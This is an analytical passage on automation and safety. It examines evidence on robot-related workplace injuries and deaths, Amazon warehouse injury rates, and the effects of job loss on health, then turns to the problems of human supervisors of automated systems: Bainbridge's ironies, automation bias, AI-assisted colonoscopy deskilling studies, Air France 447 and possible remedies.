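Deaths at work are too rare to study workplace by workplace, so Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, used totals for 33 American states from 1996 to 2010. American robot counts by industry begin only in 2004, so they compared injuries directly with a measure built from European robots, without first using it to predict American exposure. Where this measure was 10% higher, non-fatal injuries were 0.9% less common and fatal ones 1.3% more common. Injuries that led to days off showed no clear change, as in the factory data.

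Ang and colleagues convert these percentages into national totals. Exposure rose by 1.35 robots per thousand workers over the period. Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with 0.261 fewer non-fatal injuries per 100 workers, so the rise implies 0.35 fewer. Across the 141.4 million Americans employed in 1996, that is about 498,000 fewer injuries, or 33,209 a year over 15 years. The same calculation for deaths, using an effect of 0.332 fewer per 100,000 workers, gives 634 fewer deaths in total, or 42 a year.

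The division by 15 is questionable, because the rates are already yearly. If the injury rate in 2010 was 0.35 lower than it would have been had robot use stayed at its 1996 level, then about 498,000 fewer people were injured in 2010 alone. The figures of 33,209 injuries and 42 deaths make more sense as the further change in the yearly totals with each passing year. On that reading, robots were associated with 634 additional deaths in 2010, about a tenth of all workplace deaths at the sample's average rate.

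This point does not affect the comparison in money, since both sides are divided by 15. Ang and colleagues value an avoided injury at $57,400, an estimate of how much pay workers would give up to avoid one, and a death at $6.2 million to $12.3 million. At these values, the avoided injuries are worth $1.9 billion a year and the deaths cost $262 million to $516 million, so the deaths offset 14% to 27% of the gain. If an injury is valued only at its medical and other direct and indirect costs, $32,900, the deaths offset 24% to 47%.

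Both calculations probably overstate the gain because they value each avoided injury as an average one, although the injuries that became rarer were mostly milder. The death figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 12 to 73 deaths a year, and the underlying estimate depends on which other factors the researchers control for. When they control only for the age, sex and race of each state's population, the estimate is less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It becomes distinguishable from zero only when they also control for unemployment and the size of the manufacturing sector.

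The causes of death raise further doubts. Vehicles account for about 25 of the 42 additional deaths and tools for 2, while the number of deaths involving machinery did not clearly change. Ang and colleagues suggest that robots caused at least some of the deaths directly, since officials may record a mobile robot as an industrial vehicle. But they also found more deaths in a category that covers people, plants, animals and minerals, which has little to do with robots.

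Some factory workers who lost their jobs to robots may have become drivers, which is more dangerous work, though this is a guess. If so, the deaths moved to other employers. State totals would include them because they cover every worker, but a factory's own records would show only the improvement.

### Whom robots injure, and during which tasks

Another way to check the death figure is to count the people robots have killed. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the official descriptions of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and then read each case. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. The search certainly missed some, because descriptions were short before 2011 and he did not search for terms such as "manipulator". But even if he missed nine deaths out of ten, robots would have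 killed about 16 people a year. That is well below 42 a year, let alone 634, so most of the additional deaths that Ang and colleagues estimate must have other immediate causes.

In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 victims died during maintenance. Where the description gives the task, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without switching off the power, and the arm struck him. In a later case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him.

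These deaths fit one of the four results of replacement, in which the danger moves to other people, in this case those who clear and repair the machines. Maintenance was involved in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, although part of the increase may be because recent deaths are described at greater length. The number of deaths hardly changed between the two periods, while yearly installations of robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has almost certainly fallen.

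Workers' injuries depend on the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly broke legs and feet. A warehouse that replaces forklift drivers with driverless carts should therefore still expect foot injuries.

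Compensation claims include much less serious injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims from the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs, and six people left permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the total. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of the losses, for the same reason that the number of incidents was in the warehouse example with invented figures.

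Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims. Overexertion caused another 21%, for example when workers lifted parts into and out of a robot's work area, so people who load robots can still have heavy lifting to do. Falls made up 11% of claims but 30% of costs.

The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to safety standards and better robots, which is plausible because the use of robots was growing. However, some large employers insure themselves, and their injuries do not appear in the data. The manufacturing figures also undercount injuries in factories, because the official classification puts agency workers' injuries under the agency's industry. Of the 158 claims in the service sector, 98 came from agency workers whom factories had hired temporarily.

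These counts don't measure how many injuries robots prevented, and they include an injury only if someone mentioned a robot. If a packer strains a wrist trying to keep up with a robot that delivers goods faster than a colleague did, the accident report may well describe only the wrist injury.

### Work pace in Amazon's warehouses

A dispute about Amazon centres on injuries from keeping up with machines. Staff in its traditional warehouses walk along the shelves to collect goods, while in its robotic warehouses, low robots carry the shelves to people who stand at fixed workstations. A manager at a robotic site in Texas told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night as a picker. Robots have removed that walking, but workers at the stations now have to handle goods as fast as the robots bring them.

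In 2020 the American investigative newsroom Reveal published internal injury records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. The rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at warehouses with robots than at those without, according to Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020). OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* reports that the rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived.

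Reveal blamed production quotas for injuries at Amazon warehouses. Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to scan about 100 items an hour and those in robotic warehouses to scan as many as 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at OSHA, told Reveal that injuries will increase if robots move products faster and people must lift them faster to keep up.

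Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) found a more mixed result in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the pace of work. The best evidence is that the rise was sharpest around the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale. A rush of orders can explain these peaks, but the robots' presence alone cannot, because they are there all year. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported having to pick goods two to three times as fast,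 according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. These posts are weaker evidence than the injury records because people who write about their jobs online may not be typical.

Amazon reported that injuries serious enough to record were 15% less common at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022, and injuries that led to time off work were 18% less common. GeekWire noted that Amazon did not give the number of sites in each group or publish the same comparison for earlier years.

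The three sets of figures differ partly because they are based on different definitions of a bad injury. Reveal counts an injury as serious if it requires time off or restricted duties (*What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?*, 2020). Burtch and colleagues count an injury as severe only if it makes someone miss work, so a sprain that leads to lighter duties is non-severe. If fewer people at a warehouse missed work but many more moved to light duties, it would have fewer severe injuries by Burtch and colleagues' definition but more serious injuries by Reveal's.

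Differences in definition alone probably do not explain the gap. Assuming all non-severe injuries lead to restricted duties, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would produce Reveal's 50% increase only if severe injuries made up about 23% of the total at traditional sites. If they made up half, the total would rise by about 19%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the increase. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) pointed out that Reveal's comparison is a correlation. Robotic sites may also be larger, busier or quicker to record injuries. Amazon disputed Reveal's classification and said that the time off it grants for recovery inflated the numbers.

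The years also matter, because Amazon's figures come from after the period the other two cover. By then the company had changed its workstations, for example by directing heavy items to shelves at a comfortable height. The comparison sites may have changed too. If Amazon put robots in its best-suited warehouses first, the traditional sites left in 2022 may be those with the heaviest or most awkward goods, which would make the robotic sites look safer by comparison. A fair test would follow the same warehouses from before robots arrived up to the present, and Amazon has the records to do it.

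Pace is clearly a problem at Amazon, whatever the effect of the robots. OSHA's inspectors found workers at high risk of back injuries because they lifted heavy packages frequently, had to move awkwardly and worked long hours. The agency's head said that the work processes "were designed for speed but not safety", according to the US Department of Labor. Robots make a faster pace possible, but employers decide whether to require it. An employer could use robots to reduce walking without raising the quota, though output would then increase less.

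### Do the studies disagree about severity?

The results for factories and warehouses seem to contradict each other, as the following comparison shows.

| Source | Work covered | Injuries with days off | Milder injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gihleb and colleagues | US workplaces, 2005–2011 | No clear change | Fewer | Not studied |
| Ang and colleagues | All work in 33 states, 1996–2010 | No clear change | Fewer | More |
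| Burtch and colleagues | Amazon warehouses, 2016–2020 | 40% fewer | 77% more | Not studied |

Differences in tasks explain much of the contradiction. Factory robots typically take over welding or heavy lifting, which used to cause the strains that put people on light duties. Amazon's mobile robots took over the walking and much of the carrying, but people still had to grasp and pack each item, and Amazon then sped that work up. Strains should therefore fall in the factory and rise in the warehouse. A manufacturer that automated half a production line and sped up the other half might also see strains rise.

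The categories also depend on the employer's decisions. If someone with a sprained wrist can sit at a workstation and check labels, the employer can record restricted duties. If the only work available is walking and lifting, the same sprain means days off. Robotic warehouses may have more seated or standing jobs to offer. If so, part of the 40% fall in severe injuries would reflect better options for light work rather than milder injuries, and Burtch and colleagues' figures would not show the difference.

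Even so, the losses at Amazon's robotic sites could well be lower overall. A traditional warehouse with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year would have 60 and 177 with robots, or 19% more injuries in total. The total loss would still fall if a severe injury causes more than about 1.9 times the loss of a non-severe one. In the Ohio data, claims with more than a week off work cost 58 times as much on average as the rest. Ohio's categories differ from Burtch and colleagues', and compensation payments leave out most of the pain of a chronic strain, but the true ratio would have to be far below 58 to reverse the result.

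The table's only statistical estimate for deaths, by Ang and colleagues, has a wide margin of error and an unexplained link to vehicles. It is too early to conclude that robots reduce milder injuries but increase deaths. The evidence that they reduce milder injuries in factories is much stronger, since two teams found this reduction in different data.

### Harm outside the workplace

An employer's injury records leave out people who no longer work there. Gihleb and colleagues therefore also looked at the health of everyone in the exposed areas. A rise of one standard deviation in robot exposure went with 10.5% more deaths from drugs or alcohol. People also reported poor mental health on about half a day more each month, an increase of 15%. Suicides did not clearly change. For the actual growth in robots between 2005 and 2011, the increases would be about 3% in drug and alcohol deaths and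 4% in days of poor mental health. (The percentages are safer to use than the counts, because the average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 inhabitants in the paper looks far too high for a yearly rate.)

Gihleb and colleagues attribute the harm to lost jobs and the fear of losing them. Their German results support this explanation. Robots were more common in Germany than in the United States, but earlier research had found that they did not cause disruptive job losses there. Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on Germans' mental health or life satisfaction. If working beside robots were itself the problem, German workers should have suffered too. But Germany differs from the United States in many other ways, including health care and opioid supply.

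The results from hospital records are more mixed. Ang and colleagues found that 10% more exposure to robots was associated with 2.4% fewer hospital stays for injuries and with fewer stays for alcohol abuse. Mainly young people benefited. Stays related to drugs, alcohol and suicide attempts fell by 4.3% among people aged 18 to 24. Among those aged 45 to 54, stays for opioid abuse rose by 3.2% and stays for suicide attempts by 1.7%. The result for suicide attempts is the least reliable, because these stays were already rising somewhat faster before 1996 in the areas that later gained more robots.

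The two teams measured different things in different years, and someone who dies of an overdose at home is never admitted to hospital. Their results are compatible if robots spare young people injuries and cause some middle-aged people to lose jobs that they cannot easily replace. Ang and colleagues also cite O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), who found 1.8% more overdose deaths among men aged 45 to 54 for each 10% rise in exposure to robots. Replacing workers may then seem to a factory owner to have removed a crisis, because the factory records fewer accidents while former employees, their families and public hospitals bear the new losses.

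### From accidents to crises

Very few of these injuries amount to an organisational crisis. The 77 accidents that Sanders and colleagues studied injured 93 people, or about 1.2 per accident. A robot arm generally hurts the one person within its reach. At least 29 of the 41 deaths that Layne studied occurred at employers with more than 100 staff, which could survive them. As falling prices lead smaller firms to buy robots, a single death could threaten the survival of more employers.

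Average injury rates are weak evidence about rarer and larger events. In the state totals, an explosion that kills 20 people counts the same as 20 separate falls from ladders, although only the explosion is likely to close a plant. Robots could prevent explosions by keeping tired operators away from the controls, or cause them through a software fault, but either effect would barely change the number of injuries per 100 workers. The fall in sprains that Gihleb and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about accidents but almost no evidence about crises.

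Many small injuries can add up to one large problem. Amazon's warehouses recorded 14,000 serious injuries in 2019, and the rate had risen by a third since 2016, according to a Reveal article in the AI Incident Database. Amazon's managers had these figures years before the public did, so the case resembles the smouldering crises that James and Wooten describe. The injuries have not come close to threatening Amazon's survival. OSHA proposed penalties totalling $60,269 after the inspections described above. An order to slow the work would cost Amazon far more, because much of the gain from warehouse robots comes from the faster pace.

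## Supervising a machine: attention, skill and taking over

Automated workplaces need people to watch the machines as well as to load and repair them. A dispatcher follows driverless carts on a screen, a pilot monitors the autopilot, and a clerk checks the refunds that an AI agent proposes. Employers keep these supervisors mainly so that someone can step in when the machine fails. If the supervisor misses the failure or handles it badly, the organisation has a new human failure on top of the machine's.

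Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is likely in *Ironies of Automation*. The five-page paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits, but it is still the usual starting point for research on supervisors.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes two problems that arise when designers consider the operator unreliable and try to do without one. The designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. In a highly automated plant, those tasks are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

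People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. In vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, even highly motivated people could not keep up this kind of visual attention for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect rare faults. But somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators pay little attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some managers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

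Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Human judgement is a poor check on the computer's decisions if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a novice. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from the last correction.

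To diagnose the fault, operators need to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing at that moment. They learn its general behaviour by acting on it and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. The first supervisors of automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Operators who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who has just been called to the controls by an alarm does not have that time.

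All this matters most when the supervisor has to take over. That usually happens because something has gone wrong, so supervisors whose skills have declined have to do unusual things under pressure, which takes more skill than normal.

The supervisor's job can also bring back failures that the employer automated to avoid. Bainbridge describes the job as very boring but very responsible. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Stress leads to errors, low job satisfaction leads to absence, and operators who have lost their skilled work may insist on high pay as the last sign of their status. This part of the argument has less support than the rest, because it relies on a preliminary study of correlations for the link between control systems and operators' health.

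Calls to remove human operators from systems such as nuclear plants explain the paper's emphasis on keeping the operator. Managers, designers and regulators made these calls after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses the paper's title. Strauch also cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

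The argument applies best to machines that rarely fail and cannot stop safely when they do, such as aircraft, which need a skilled person to take over within seconds. It applies less well to a driverless cart, which can halt in front of an obstacle without anyone having to take over that quickly.

### Complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong, or missing a problem that other evidence shows because the machine did not flag it. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task that kept it in practice.

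Some doctors examine a patient's bowel with a camera while an AI system draws boxes around possible growths. A complacent doctor scans the rest of the picture less carefully than they should, given how often the system misses growths. A doctor with automation bias treats a boxed fold as a growth even though they can see it looks normal, or passes over a growth in plain view because it has no box. A deskilled doctor misses growths when the system is out of order, despite looking as carefully as ever.

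Switching the machine off helps to distinguish complacency and automation bias from deskilling. The first two require a machine to rely on, so they should end soon after it is off. Deskilling becomes visible only once the machine is off, and it lasts until practice restores the skill. In a real accident the three can be hard to separate, because a doctor who has become worse at recognising growths also has more reason to trust the machine's boxes.

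Someone who rarely checks a machine's work is not necessarily complacent. If an AI agent gets two refunds in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs a few euros, a clerk who samples one refund in fifty may be checking about enough. Judging whether someone was complacent therefore requires estimating how often the machine makes errors and how much each one costs. After an accident, investigators can easily forget this and treat any missed check as negligence.

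The standard review of the research is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. This suggests that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness. An employer who saves on staff by giving one dispatcher both a screen of carts to watch and a telephone to answer is probably creating the conditions for it.

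Automation bias can have a social cause too. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Agreeing with the machine may seem less risky for the expert, even when it is worse for the patient.

### How performance changes with more automation

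In 2014 human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it had more autonomy within a function, or if it chose and carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. They calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and +1, for each experiment and averaged the results. A positive value means the outcome rises with the degree of automation.

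| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

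The biggest drop came when the machine began to choose the action instead of only analysing the information. In experiments that made this change, the average for takeovers was −0.90. That figure comes from only two experiments, both by members of the team that pooled the results, so it is weak evidence for a design rule.

These correlations are also calculated from ranks, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size. We cannot tell from a tau of −0.34 how many more takeovers fail. The participants were students in all but four experiments, and none of the experiments trained people beforehand by exposing them to automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning regard complex workplaces as essentially unpredictable and would rather derive design principles from studying them directly than predict performance from such experiments.

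Studies of partly automated cars have also had mixed results on drivers' mental workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found an unsuitable level, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Studies of doctors come closer to ordinary work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

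*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

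Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done afterwards with the AI off. This fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, so using it did not clearly make up for the fall. Across all examinations after the change, with and without AI, the clinics found adenomas in 24.0% of patients. If AI caused the decline, introducing it lowered the clinics' overall detection rate. Trials that compare doctors with and without AI would then also exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may already have got worse by using it.

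There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. Doctors do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and the time they took would have shown whether they were rushing, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of all patients.

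The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

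The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare in this sample to be sure.

If the decline is real, it may come from a change in the doctors' habits, as Osmani suggested, rather than from deskilling. Three months is very little time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years, and the doctors still did 47% of their examinations in the second period without AI. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists moved their eyes less across the picture when AI was helping them. If this habit carried over to examinations without AI, it would explain the decline better than lack of practice does.

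van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter under the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading. They suggest that doctors with a reliable detection aid may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

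A later Norwegian trial, on which Mori also worked, found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
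|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Once the AI was removed, the rise mostly disappeared after adjustment for the patients' characteristics, so AI helped these doctors, but they did not clearly learn from it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error after the AI was removed includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a large lasting decline unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one.

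The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after the AI is removed. The Norwegian trial also ran from 2021 to 2025, long enough for doctors to improve or decline for other reasons. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

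There is little other evidence. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may well improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. For now, it is more plausible that working with AI changes how experienced doctors look for abnormalities than that it quickly destroys their ability to find them.

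### Air France 447

Unlike an endoscopist, who can look again when unsure, a pilot who takes over from an autopilot may have only a few minutes to find out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later, and the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

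The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode without the envelope protection that normally prevents a stall. The engines and control surfaces still worked. The crew had mainly lost reliable speed data, and most of it came back within about a minute.

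The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening from instrument readings that made little sense. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

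The stall warning probably added to the confusion. At very low measured speeds, the computer rejected the data it needed to detect a stall, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning resumed. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The case closely fits Bainbridge's account of taking over. The co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and they had to do both at once, at night, without clearly understanding what was happening. The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so the case does not fit her account of monitoring. Complacency therefore explains little of this accident, and better vigilance would probably not have prevented it.

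Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so the crash is weak evidence of how often takeovers fail. But the envelope protection that helped make the A330's generation the safest depended on the speed data, so the crew lost it when the readings failed.

### When fewer failures cost more

As in the warehouse example, losses can rise while failures fall, even when someone supervises the machine. Suppose people doing a task by hand fail 10 times per 1,000 tasks, and each failure causes a loss of 1 unit. A machine makes 2 errors per 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor catches one error in ten, which leaves 1.8 failures. If each of these causes a loss of 10 units, the expected loss per 1,000 tasks rises from 10 to 18 units, although failures fall by 82%.

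In general, let $h$ be the number of failures by hand, $m$ the number of machine errors, $c$ the share of them that the supervisor catches and $k$ the cost of a machine failure relative to a human one. The machine lowers the expected loss only if

$$m(1-c)k < h$$

With the figures above, the break-even value of $k$ is 10 divided by 1.8, or about 5.6. The actual value might be higher if nobody notices a machine failure until it has affected many customers, or if the person who takes over is out of practice and makes it worse. In a task where errors are equally easy to spot and fix whoever makes them, $k$ would be close to 1 and the machine would be far better.

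The assumed catch rate of one in ten is not far-fetched. If a supervisor caught every error in the first half-hour of an eight-hour shift and none afterwards, and errors were spread evenly, the rate would be about 6%. Breaks and changes of task would raise it.

The same figures show what different remedies would have to achieve.

| Arrangement | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Cost of each | Expected loss |
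|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the task | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Machine, supervisor catches 10% | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Machine, supervisor catches 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine, supervisor catches 10%, better takeovers halve the cost | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Machine without a supervisor | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The supervisor in this example reduces the loss by only 2 units per 1,000 tasks, the difference between the second row and the last. An employer who relies on such a person as the main safeguard has very little protection. A supervisor who caught half of the errors would only bring the loss back to its level before automation.

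### Practice, simulators, alarms and shutdown

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In the example, suppose that supervisors do one task in twenty by hand and that this practice is what halves the loss from machine failures. The additional manual errors then raise the expected loss only slightly, from the 9 in the table to 9.05. But practice may not help that much. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, but the Polish endoscopists worked without AI almost half of the time and their detection rate still fell. If habit was the problem there, hospitals would need to train doctors to search differently as well as more often. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, which would at least show whether the training works.

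Where manual control is too dangerous or expensive, operators can practise on simulators. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training also has to include general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Loss of airspeed readings was a known fault by 2009, and training for it at high altitude might well have helped the crew of Air France 447. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience at work. Managers also have the most trouble justifying the expense for these systems.

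Alarms make up for poor vigilance, and in the example they would raise $c$. Too many alarms help little, because a wall of flashing red lights confuses operators. The table leaves out the drawbacks of false alarms, and some of the Norwegian endoscopists found the AI's sound signal disturbing. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted machines to fail obviously and to report unusual movements while there was still time to act. Adding faults on purpose to keep operators alert would backfire, because they would stop trusting the machine.

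Designers can also leave more of the decision to the person. The pooled experiments suggest that takeovers go better when people still choose the action, and Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, it should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow. Both proposals make routine performance somewhat worse. They make sense for an AI agent that approves large loans, where a few minutes' delay does little harm, but not for a safety system that has to react within a second.

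Automatic shutdown avoids the need for a skilled takeover. It is the simplest solution when stopping is easy and cheap, as it is for a single driverless cart. But if one fault stops every cart on the site, the firm avoids a possible accident by accepting a certain interruption, which can be expensive, as the warehouse example at the beginning showed. Aircraft designers cannot use this remedy because aircraft have to keep flying.

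### Can the remedies make things worse?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the criticism of automation to most of these remedies. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people work as a defect, although organisations depend on it. Designers and managers cannot foresee every condition, so people have to adapt. Trying to make them behave uniformly may increase the need to adapt while reducing their ability to do so.

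Procedures are the clearest example. A procedure describes work as its author imagines it, which always differs somewhat from the work people actually do. In an unusual situation, breaking the rule can be safer than following it. Bainbridge had noted a similar contradiction in companies that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

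New equipment can create extra work. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study of a monitoring system for heart surgery patients, which worked largely because hospital staff made up for its design. Before each operation, staff had to label channels, reset sensors and rearrange windows to get a display that let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen.

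The objection to training is less convincing, because Hollnagel and Dekker also show that people can have too little training. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots had to deal with software that nobody had told them about, and more training would have given them more ways to respond. The useful distinction is between training that restricts people to a fixed routine and training that prepares them for surprises, and simulator practice can do either.

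Hollnagel and Dekker also do not measure how often the remedies backfire. They give examples and a theory. Airline accidents fell over a long period as training increased, procedures became stricter and automation spread, which would be surprising if these measures usually made matters worse. The objection is more useful as a warning about particular remedies, which managers can test by asking staff what gets in their way. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking them for "the stupidest thing" the organisation makes them do to get the equipment to work.

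Removing the supervisor is the most radical remedy. In the example, it raises the expected loss from 18 to 20 units per 1,000 tasks, so an employer would still save money if the supervisor cost more than 2 units. It would also end the pretence that someone is checking. This may be sensible where errors are cheap and reversible, such as small refunds. Where errors are expensive, a person may be the only defence against unforeseen faults, which the calculation leaves out.

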